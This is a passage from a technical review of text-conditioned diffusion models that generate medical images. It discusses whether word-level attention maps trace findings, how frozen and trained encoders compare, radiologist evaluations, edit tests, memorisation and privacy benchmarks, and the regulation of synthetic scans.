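Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that models trained for high image quality have "no semantic understanding of their conditional input" and rely on confounders, features that merely tend to accompany a disease. Their classifier results make the claim about semantic understanding hard to accept. With the trained encoder, attention to the words for pleural effusion located the effusion less accurately than guessing, but the classifier recognised effusions in the generated images with an AUC of 79.6%. The prompt clearly affected the images, and the end-of-text token is an obvious route for that effect, as in Yi and colleagues' experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

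The classifier results don't rule out confounders, though. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a generator could learn to draw the drain, and a classifier could learn to use it as evidence of a pneumothorax. The classifier could then report a pneumothorax in a generated image that doesn't convincingly show one.

Two interventions that the study did not include would separate these possibilities better than maps can. In the first, a researcher would delete the mention of a small left effusion from a prompt before encoding, then generate again from the same seeds. If the effusion disappeared and the rest of the chest stayed much the same, the model would have learned what the phrase means. In the second, the researcher would keep the phrase and, after encoding, blank either its positions or the end-of-text token. If my explanation is right, blanking the phrase should do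 little in the trained model, and blanking the end-of-text token should remove the effusion.

The poor maps are good evidence that attention fails to trace the influence of individual words, but they only weakly suggest that the model hasn't learned what the words mean. A clinician who relies on such a map would be misled whether or not it has.

### Varied prompts

The paper also claims that more varied training prompts make a model more interpretable. It compares training on real impressions (high variety), 100 impressions per disease written by ChatGPT (medium), and bare disease names (low). The table shows the CNR on real impressions that name the disease.

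| Training prompts | Encoder trained | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Real impressions | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT impressions | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Disease names | 0.29 | 0.80 |

With the frozen encoder, medium variety gave by far the worst result. With the trained encoder, less variety gave better scores, though all three were poor. Real impressions also matched the test sentences, which gave them an advantage. The table supports training on the kind of text that users will write, but not a general rule about variety.

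### Later tests with frozen encoders

I found no independent repeat of the comparison between a frozen and a trained encoder. There are several further tests of frozen ones.

Vilouras, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Medical Phrase Grounding with Off-the-shelf Diffusion Models*, tested a public chest X-ray model with a frozen CLIP encoder. They averaged attention maps from the middle layers and timesteps over all the words in each sentence, and measured an average AUC of 73.9% and a CNR of 0.84, fairly close to the earlier results. In a separate test on 694 sentences that named the disease, all the words together gave a CNR of 0.76, but the disease name alone gave 0.31.

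Vilouras and colleagues attribute this to words such as "right" and "bibasilar" (at the base of both lungs), which help locate a finding. Split disease names probably aren't the main problem, because "pneumonia", the only disease name their tokenizer kept whole, had a CNR of just 0.05. With a frozen encoder, the whole sentence therefore seems to locate a finding more reliably than the disease name does.

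In *Generate to Ground*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025), two of whom also worked on the original study, compared frozen text encoders in Stable Diffusion 1.5. CXR-BERT, which was trained on chest X-rays and their reports, raised the average CNR from 0.72 with CLIP to 1.21, and the overlap with the boxes from 41% to 54%. In a separate comparison, two other medical encoders, Med-KEBERT and CXR-CLIP, scored 0.55 and 0.58, worse than ordinary CLIP, so medical training alone was not enough. Nützel and colleagues think CXR-BERT's advantage comes from training that matches both individual words to image regions and whole reports to whole images.

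However, image quality was lower. The X-ray version of FID was 18.0 with CXR-BERT and 14.5 with frozen CLIP. The trained encoder in the earlier study scored 7.7, but that study used a different version of Stable Diffusion.

CXR-BERT does not guarantee a separate map for each word either. Its end-of-text token located findings about as well as the average of the words before it. The start token also did well, which the researchers interpret as information the model gets from the image alone. But BERT-type encoders process text in both directions, so the start token can also carry information from the whole report.

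All these scores depend on giving the model the real X-ray. The model with CXR-BERT had a CNR of 1.23 when it received a noisy copy of the real X-ray at every step, but 0.77 when it had only the prompt and classifier-free guidance. Some drop is unavoidable because, without the real X-ray, the model generates a new image whose effusion need not lie inside the box drawn on the original. Phrase grounding therefore measures how well a generator finds a described disease in an existing image. To test the maps on generated X-rays, radiologists would have to draw boxes on those images.

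A frozen encoder can also be combined with a small amount of training. Vilouras, Stogiannidis and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models*, found that attention in a frozen-CLIP model often spread to unrelated regions. They kept the whole network fixed and adjusted only the vectors for anatomical terms, in three steps:

1. Use 1,000 annotated X-rays to find the usual position and size of each anatomical region, and represent it as a soft spot on the image.
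2. Reduce each prompt to a location and a disease, such as "bibasilar atelectasis".
3. Adjust the location vectors so that the prompt's attention falls on the matching spot, with a penalty when the maps of different words overlap.

Training took about three hours on one graphics card and used 6,480 examples. The average CNR rose from 0.93 to 1.37, and for pneumothorax it rose from −0.07 to 1.38. On X-rays from a different collection, the average rose from 0.97 to 1.80, so the vectors had not just adapted to one hospital.

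But the method trains the maps to highlight the region the prompt names, which is close to what the test measures. As with the tuned vectors of Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, a better map isn't evidence that the word has more influence on a generated picture.

Vilouras and colleagues also found that removing words such as "mild" and "severe" hardly changed the scores of the models they compared, and concluded that the models largely ignore severity. The maps may be largely unaffected by severity words, but such a word could still change the size of a generated effusion without having a region of its own.

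### Newer medical generators

Recent models with frozen text encoders can produce high-quality images. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) built ChexGen, a diffusion transformer that receives text encodings from a frozen T5 encoder through cross-attention. They trained it on about 960,000 image–text pairs and then on 45,000 pairs with real impressions. On the X-ray version of FID, where lower is better, ChexGen scored 0.57 and RoentGen scored 6.80. Two radiologists rated how well 150 images matched their reports on a scale from −2 to 2. The radiologists' average ratings were 1.41 and 0.49 for ChexGen, and 0.73 and −0.14 for RoentGen.

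ChexGen also had a newer architecture and far more data, so freezing the encoder was not necessarily what made it better. Ji and colleagues' quality tests cover realism, variety and agreement with the report, but not whether attention to a word falls on the right finding. ChexGen can also take a box or an outline as input, which lets the user specify a finding's location instead of inferring it from attention.

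Other developers still train the encoder. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.1's CLIP encoder together with its U-Net to generate CT scans from prompts that give the patient's age, sex and COVID-19 status. Age and sex have no single region in a scan, so phrase grounding could not test those words even with perfect maps.

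Adapters add a small number of trainable weights to a fixed network, but limited evidence suggests that they are not a safe compromise between freezing and training the text encoder. In one example from Nützel and colleagues, a CLIP encoder fine-tuned with LoRA, a common type of adapter, produced maps that followed the ribs instead of the disease. Putting adapters only in the denoiser would leave the word vectors unchanged. *Prompt to Polyp* (Chaichuk, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA versions of FLUX.1 and Kandinsky with a small model that has a clinical text encoder, using colonoscopy and radiology images. The large models produced more realistic images, but the paper compared image quality and computing requirements, not localisation.

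Benchmarks give developers little reason to check whether a generator's word-level maps still work. *CheXGenBench* (2025) scores chest X-ray generators on realism, privacy and usefulness for training other models, so a generator would lose no points if its maps stopped working.

The question is open for models with joint attention, such as FLUX.1, because freezing the text encoder fixes only the text vectors that enter the first block.

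### Training conditions that favour tracing

The evidence supports freezing the text encoder from the start when fine-tuning a CLIP-based U-Net on medical images. It comes from one group's direct comparison, but the difference was large and held for seven of eight findings. The frozen version also took about 240 GPU-hours instead of 580, partly because it trained for fewer steps.

CXR-BERT is the best-supported encoder for localisation, and SapBERT's results suggest that a frozen medical encoder can convey the details of a report as well as a trained CLIP encoder. No study has measured both localisation and how well report details are conveyed for both CXR-BERT and SapBERT, so a developer would have to test a candidate encoder. Training on real reports is sensible if users will write similar text.

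Developers should also measure localisation during training, because FID can improve while the word-level maps get worse. The most useful check would be the signed CNR, computed separately for the disease name, the location words, the end-of-text token and the padding. If only the end-of-text token scores well, the model may still draw the right disease, but its attention maps can no longer show which word was responsible.

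## Checking where the content of synthetic medical images comes from

A developer who freezes the text encoder and monitors localisation during training still has to check the finished images. The errors that matter depend on what the images are for.

When synthetic images are used to train a diagnostic model, the prompt usually doubles as the label. If the generator leaves out a requested pneumothorax, the diagnostic model learns from a healthy lung labelled as collapsed. It can also learn to treat unrequested details, such as a chest drain, as false signs of disease. In teaching, an image that shows a finding on the wrong side or at the wrong severity can do as much harm as one that omits it, because students rely on the caption.

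A third use is the "what if" image, which shows a real patient's X-ray as it might look without a disease. In *PRISM*, a short introduction to an image editor of that name, Havaei proposes using such images to help doctors make decisions. In these images, any change other than the requested one is an error. In all three uses, the generator may also reproduce a real patient's scan, which defeats the purpose of sharing synthetic images instead of real ones.

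The usual quality measures barely detect these errors. *A Systematic Review on Synthetic Medical Images Generation* (Waheed, Noor and Ashraf, 2026) compared 120 studies mainly by FID and two measures of similarity to a reference image. None of these three measures checks whether an effusion is on the side specified in the prompt.

### What radiologists see in the images

In *CSEval*, Cronshaw, Vilouras and colleagues (2026) generated 310 chest X-rays from short prompts such as "small left pleural effusion". A radiologist scored each image from 0 to 2, giving a 1 for the right disease in the wrong place or at the wrong severity. The table shows the radiologist's average scores beside two automatic scores: BioViL-T, a chest X-ray counterpart of the CLIP score, and RadGraph, which again compares the prompt with an automatic report on the image.

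| Finding in the prompt | Radiologist (0–2) | BioViL-T | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 1.70 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Pleural effusion | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Opacification | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

An average of 0.14 means that at least 85% of the pneumothorax images got a 0. BioViL-T nevertheless rated them slightly above the opacification images. RadGraph put the four findings in the radiologist's order, but its low score for effusions is misleading, probably because a full report mentions much more than a four-word prompt. For individual images, its rank correlation with the radiologist was 0.375, against 0.291 for BioViL-T, so neither could replace the radiologist. (The radiologist also knew which disease each prompt named, which may have made the scores more generous.)

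*Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (Schuit, Parra and Besa, 2025) tested the presence and absence of findings separately. The researchers prompted RoentGen with either the name of a finding or "No" followed by the name, then asked three radiologists whether the label fitted the image. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the radiologists judged the finding to be present.

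| Finding | Real X-ray with it | Real X-ray without it | Prompt names it | Prompt says "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 48 | 37 | 92 | 78 |
| Enlarged heart outline | 85 | 30 | 100 | 47 |
| Lung opacity | 42 | 7 | 27 | 38 |
| Pleural effusion | 70 | 5 | 83 | 2 |

The last two columns serve as a deletion test for the word "No". The word worked almost perfectly for pleural effusion but did very little for atelectasis, much like "without" when FLUX.1 was asked for rooms without a cat. Prompts for lung opacity produced it less often than prompts that ruled it out, although with about 20 images per prompt this reversal could be chance. Even in real X-rays, the radiologists recognised fewer than half of the cases of atelectasis, which shows how hard the task was at a resolution of 256×256.

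Unrequested findings are at least as common as missing ones. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses RoentGen to add a disease to a real X-ray. Two readers who didn't know the prompts judged 800 edited images. They saw the requested finding in 89–99% of cases for six diseases, 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules. But they also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs (edema), and in 35–50% of those meant to show one of the other diseases. The 92% makes some medical sense, because heart failure often causes edema, but a hernia, one of the other diseases, doesn't enlarge the heart. The readers saw no unedited X-rays, so we don't know how often they would have called a normal heart enlarged.

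Radiologists also disagree with each other. In the ratings for Ji and colleagues, the two radiologists were about 0.9 points apart on average, which is more than the 0.6 to 0.7 points separating ChexGen and RoentGen.

Judging whether an image looks real cannot replace these checks. In the study by Schuit and colleagues, radiologists who guessed identified the synthetic image only 50.4% of the time, yet many of those convincing images contradicted their prompts. Readers in *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025) spotted 74% of synthetic X-rays, but that figure also doesn't measure whether the images showed the right findings.

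### Editing one finding in a CT report

Panaccione, Lomurno and Matteucci (2026), in *One, No One and One Hundred Thousand CTs*, apply the fixed-seed prompt edit to five public generators that turn radiology reports into three-dimensional chest CTs. They take a real report, rewrite every statement about one finding and leave the rest unchanged. Each generator produces CTs from both versions with the same three seeds, and a segmentation program measures the result. An effusion counts as present if it measures at least 5 millilitres. The effect of adding an effusion to the report is the increase in the share of CTs that show one, averaged over seeds as in the red sofa example.

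The test used 567 edits that added or removed an effusion and 120 that changed the size of the heart. The two generators with the most realistic CTs made use of the report as a whole but barely responded to an added effusion. The most responsive generators produced less realistic and less diverse CTs. A developer who chose a generator by realism would therefore have picked one that barely responds to an added effusion.

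Rarity may explain part of this, since in 41% of the effusion additions the edited report described a combination of findings that no training scan had. But rare combinations are a main reason for wanting synthetic scans. Truncation could also explain the result for any single report. Text encoders cut off long reports, at 256 tokens in one of the generators, and a sentence beyond the limit cannot affect the image. The toolkit checks for truncation before it runs the tests.

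Panaccione and colleagues also check the rest of the body. For tissue more than 50 millimetres from the effusion, they compare the edit's effect with that of a new seed:

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_i\|\mu_i^{\text{edited}}-\mu_i^{\text{original}}\|^2}{\sum_i\big(v_i^{\text{edited}}+v_i^{\text{original}}\big)}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $v_i$ are the mean and variance of brightness over seeds for case $i$. If an edit shifts the mean at one point by 6 units and the variances are 20 and 25, then $\theta=36/45=0.8$. When $\theta$ is above 1, the edit systematically changes distant anatomy more than a new seed does. $\theta$ is a better measure than the raw difference between two CTs because small changes grow during denoising whatever their cause.

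### Subtracting a healthy version of the same patient

PRISM, the editor by Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. Its text encoder stays frozen. CheXpert comes with labels instead of reports, so the researchers turned the labels into captions such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly". An edit takes four steps:

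1. Add noise to the latent of the real X-ray.
2. Remove the noise again while the denoiser receives an edited prompt, such as one for a patient with no finding.
3. Discard the result if the change in CLIP's image vector points in too different a direction from the change in its text vector.
4. Subtract the edited image from the original to get a difference map.

Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues (2025), in *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging*, use much the same subtraction to point out diseased areas. They state the assumption behind it: a patient's diseased and healthy images differ only in the signs of disease. Let $x$ be the original, $\hat x$ the generated healthy version and $x^*$ the X-ray that this patient would really have without the disease. Then

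$$x-\hat x=(x-x^*)+(x^*-\hat x).$$

The first bracket represents the disease, and the second represents all the generator's errors. Nobody can separate the two because $x^*$ doesn't exist.

The second bracket is not small in practice. In the data that Siddiqui and colleagues used, most X-rays with viral pneumonia came from children and most healthy ones from adults, so the model may also have learned to associate "healthy" with being older. FID between generated healthy images and real ones was 110.7 for the viral pneumonia group, compared with 45.1 for COVID-19. The researchers also masked out everything outside the lungs in the published maps, which makes the maps tidier but hides any changes there.

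Kumar and colleagues found examples of the problem in their own model, PRISM. Removing an enlarged heart from an X-ray also removed the pacemaker, while removing an effusion from the same patient left the pacemaker in place. When they asked PRISM to remove medical devices from another X-ray, the patient also looked more female. The difference map for the enlarged heart therefore accurately shows what PRISM associates with the word "cardiomegaly", but it misrepresents the disease by including the pacemaker.

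Their two summary scores wouldn't show this. The first is the average absolute difference between the original and edited images, which was 0.031 when PRISM removed devices and 0.091 for an older method. A pacemaker that covers 1% of the image and changes by 0.5 adds only 0.005 to that average. The second is how far a classifier's prediction moves, which was 0.845 for PRISM and 0.781 for the older method, but the researchers used a different classifier for each method. A prediction can also move just as far when the generator removes a device the classifier associates with the disease instead of the disease itself.

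One easy control is to run the same procedure with the prompt unchanged. Kumar and colleagues did this, and their classifier's outputs hardly changed, although small lettering in the corner of the X-rays became illegible. Subtracting the edited image from this reconstruction, instead of from the original, would cancel errors unrelated to the edit, but it would not restore the pacemaker.

The same uncertainty affects tests of diagnostic models. Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod to add one disease to normal X-rays, then ran four existing models on the results. The models' predictions for other diseases also changed, which the researchers interpret as shortcut learning. But RoentMod often enlarges the heart when nobody requested it, so a model that predicts an enlarged heart may be correct. When the researchers tested the model they had trained themselves, they did use the readers' counts of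 unrequested findings as a reference. The results for the four existing models need the same correction before anyone can tell how much those models rely on shortcuts.

Even so, adding edited images to the training data raised the accuracy of the researchers' own model on several diseases, and PRISM's edits raised a classifier's accuracy on effusions from 80% to 88%. But each RoentMod image was made by requesting only one disease, and training on these images made the model tend to underpredict a second one.

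### Prompts that return the same X-ray

A generator that has memorised a training image can reproduce it from the right prompt. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, searched for such prompts among the unique texts in MIMIC-CXR, using RadEdit, a generator trained partly on that collection. The score is

$$d_{\mathrm{mem}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\varnothing)\big\|_2,$$

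where $e_p$ is the encoded prompt and $e_\varnothing$ the encoded empty prompt. It is the difference that guidance amplifies, averaged over the denoising steps. The reasoning is that a memorised prompt pulls every run towards the same image whatever the starting noise, which takes a large push at each step.

Dutt called the top 1% of prompts memorised. One of them begins "AP chest compared to", followed by a row of underscores, and gave nearly identical X-rays from different seeds. MIMIC-CXR's publishers use the underscores to replace dates, names and other identifying details, and this marker occurs in 21,373 unique prompts. When Dutt scored each token in the memorised prompts, the marker consistently ranked first.

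The proposed explanation is that the marker is unlike any other token and appears often enough for the model to associate it with particular images. It's unclear how frequency would help, because a token shared by 21,373 prompts can't identify one patient by itself, though it could in combination with the rest of the text. RadEdit's text encoder also mixes information between token positions, so a high score at the marker may partly reflect the neighbouring tokens.

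The tests of remedies also suggest that the marker isn't the main cause. Dutt replaced it with random words or random numbers, or deleted it. If the generator needed the marker to retrieve the stored image, deleting it should have stopped the generator from reproducing that image. But the average distance between 50 images from one prompt rose only from 0.38 to between 0.42 and 0.45, and the images still looked alike. The remaining words may be enough to retrieve the stored image.

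Similar images from different seeds suggest that a model has copied training images, but they don't prove it, because distilled models also produce similar images without copying. A match with a particular training X-ray would be decisive. Dutt's advice to vary the markers and rewrite the captions before training is sensible whether or not the model has copied. *CheXGenBench* offers some support for this advice, since training on rewritten captions lowered the risk of re-identification and improved the images.

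### Realism, privacy and usefulness in one benchmark

*CheXGenBench* compares 11 image generators on MIMIC-CXR. It trains nine of them for 20 passes over the same 237,388 images, the smaller ones in full and the larger ones through LoRA adapters. It uses the other two, RadEdit and LLM-CXR, as released.

To test privacy, the benchmark has each model generate ten images from each of 2,000 training prompts. A network that scores whether two X-rays come from the same patient compares each image with the real X-ray for that prompt. The benchmark keeps the highest of the ten scores and labels anything above 0.85 high-risk. To test usefulness, it trains other models, including a disease classifier and a model that outlines the collarbones, on a mix of real and synthetic images.

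The table shows seven of the models. The prompt match is a BioViL-T score, and the collarbone score measures overlap with the reference outline, where 1 is perfect.

| Training images from | FID | Prompt match | High-risk prompts, % | Disease classifier, AUC | Collarbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays only | – | – | – | 0.73 | 0.669 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 118.9 | 0.33 | 24.9 | 0.76 | 0.586 |
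| RadEdit | 69.7 | 0.68 | 19.0 | 0.76 | 0.667 |
| PixArt-Σ | 60.2 | 0.70 | 22.1 | 0.76 | 0.671 |
| SANA | 54.2 | 0.70 | 22.1 | 0.76 | 0.667 |
| LLM-CXR | 71.2 | 0.32 | 21.0 | 0.75 | 0.642 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 91.3 | 0.04 | 11.8 | 0.73 | 0.612 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 122.4 | 0.04 | 9.8 | 0.73 | 0.562 |

Even poor images helped the classifier, so a gain in diagnostic accuracy is weak evidence that synthetic images show what their prompts requested. The poor images worsened results for outlining the collarbones, which needs finer detail. Results for writing radiology reports were similar. SANA's images raised agreement with real reports from 0.21 to 0.26 on RadGraph, while those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered it to 0.19.

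The adapter-trained models look safest for privacy, and the benchmark's explanation is that they have limited capacity to memorise. But FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also barely followed the prompts, and an image that has little to do with a patient's report is less likely to resemble that patient.

The benchmark's most alarming claim is that an average synthetic image is about as identifiable as a real X-ray. Two real X-rays of the same patient score 0.59 on average, and SANA's images score 0.55. The comparison is uneven because the synthetic figure uses the best of ten attempts. A fairer comparison would include the best of ten real X-rays from other patients with similar reports. The high-risk cases still deserve attention, especially because images showing disease carried more risk than healthy ones.

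Images of rare diseases were also the least realistic. SANA's FID was 44.6 for X-rays without findings and 199.5 for a rare group of pleural abnormalities. Across diseases, image quality correlated strongly with frequency in the training data (0.947). FID is higher on small samples, so sample size may explain some of this gap.

### Prototypes for synthetic breast MRI

Dey and Saikia (2026), in *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, try to trace generated breast MRI back to training images. Their generator receives noise and an outline of the breast, but no prompt. Afterwards, a separate network compares patches of the generated image with prototypes learned from real scans and converts the similarities into influence scores $n_j$ that sum to 1.

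Their faithfulness score for an image $x$ and $m$ prototypes $p_j$ is

$$F(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j\,\mathrm{corr}(p_j,x).$$

If one prototype has an influence of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.8, and a second has an influence of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.4, the score is $(0.56+0.12)/2=0.34$. The best of three prototype networks scored 0.153, and the other two scored 0.142 and 0.097.

These numbers are difficult to interpret. Dey and Saikia give the range as 0 to 1, but since the influences sum to 1, the formula can never exceed $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of prototypes. Ten perfectly correlated prototypes would score 0.1, so scores from networks with different numbers of prototypes aren't comparable. A score of 0.153 implies either at most six prototypes or a calculation that differs from the published formula.

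More importantly, both factors measure resemblance. Computing the score doesn't involve changing or inspecting the generator, and the same network could score a real MRI. The score therefore doesn't test faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. One way to test it would be to remove the training scans behind one prototype, retrain the generator and check whether the pattern disappears from its images. *Patronus* avoids part of the problem by building its prototypes into the generator.

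### A record is not an explanation

A record of how an image was made would list the prompt that reached the generator, the seed, the exact model version, the number of denoising steps and the guidance strength. Panaccione and colleagues also calculate each seed from the case's identifier, so that anyone can derive it again. With such a record, a second researcher can reproduce the image, then rerun the generation without one phrase to see what that phrase changed, which the record alone doesn't show.

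A very detailed record of where a prompt came from is easy to mistake for evidence that the generator followed it. In *Evidence-Based Text-Conditioned 3D CT Synthesis for Ovarian Cancer* (2026), a program writes the report from outlines and measurements of tumours on a real CT, so every phrase about a tumour's size or density can be traced to a marked region of that scan. This documents the source of the text very well, but testing whether the generator followed a phrase when it drew a new CT requires an edit like those of Panaccione and colleagues.

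Regulation deals mostly with records. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices with AI, it also requires providers to document where their training data came from and to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommended that manufacturers describe their training and test data and tell users about a device's limitations. None of these provisions addresses how the words in a prompt affect the image, so a manufacturer could fully document a set of synthetic X-rays without knowing whether the word "left" in the prompts had caused any of the effusions to appear on the left.

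*CheXGenBench* describes the assumption that synthetic images are automatically anonymous as a blind spot in health privacy laws such as HIPAA in the US, and recommends handling realistic synthetic images as carefully as patient records. It also mentions proposed scorecards for synthetic medical data, which would report realism, usefulness and privacy. Adding the results of same-seed edits to these scorecards would show buyers which findings a generator produces when prompted and which it adds without being prompted.
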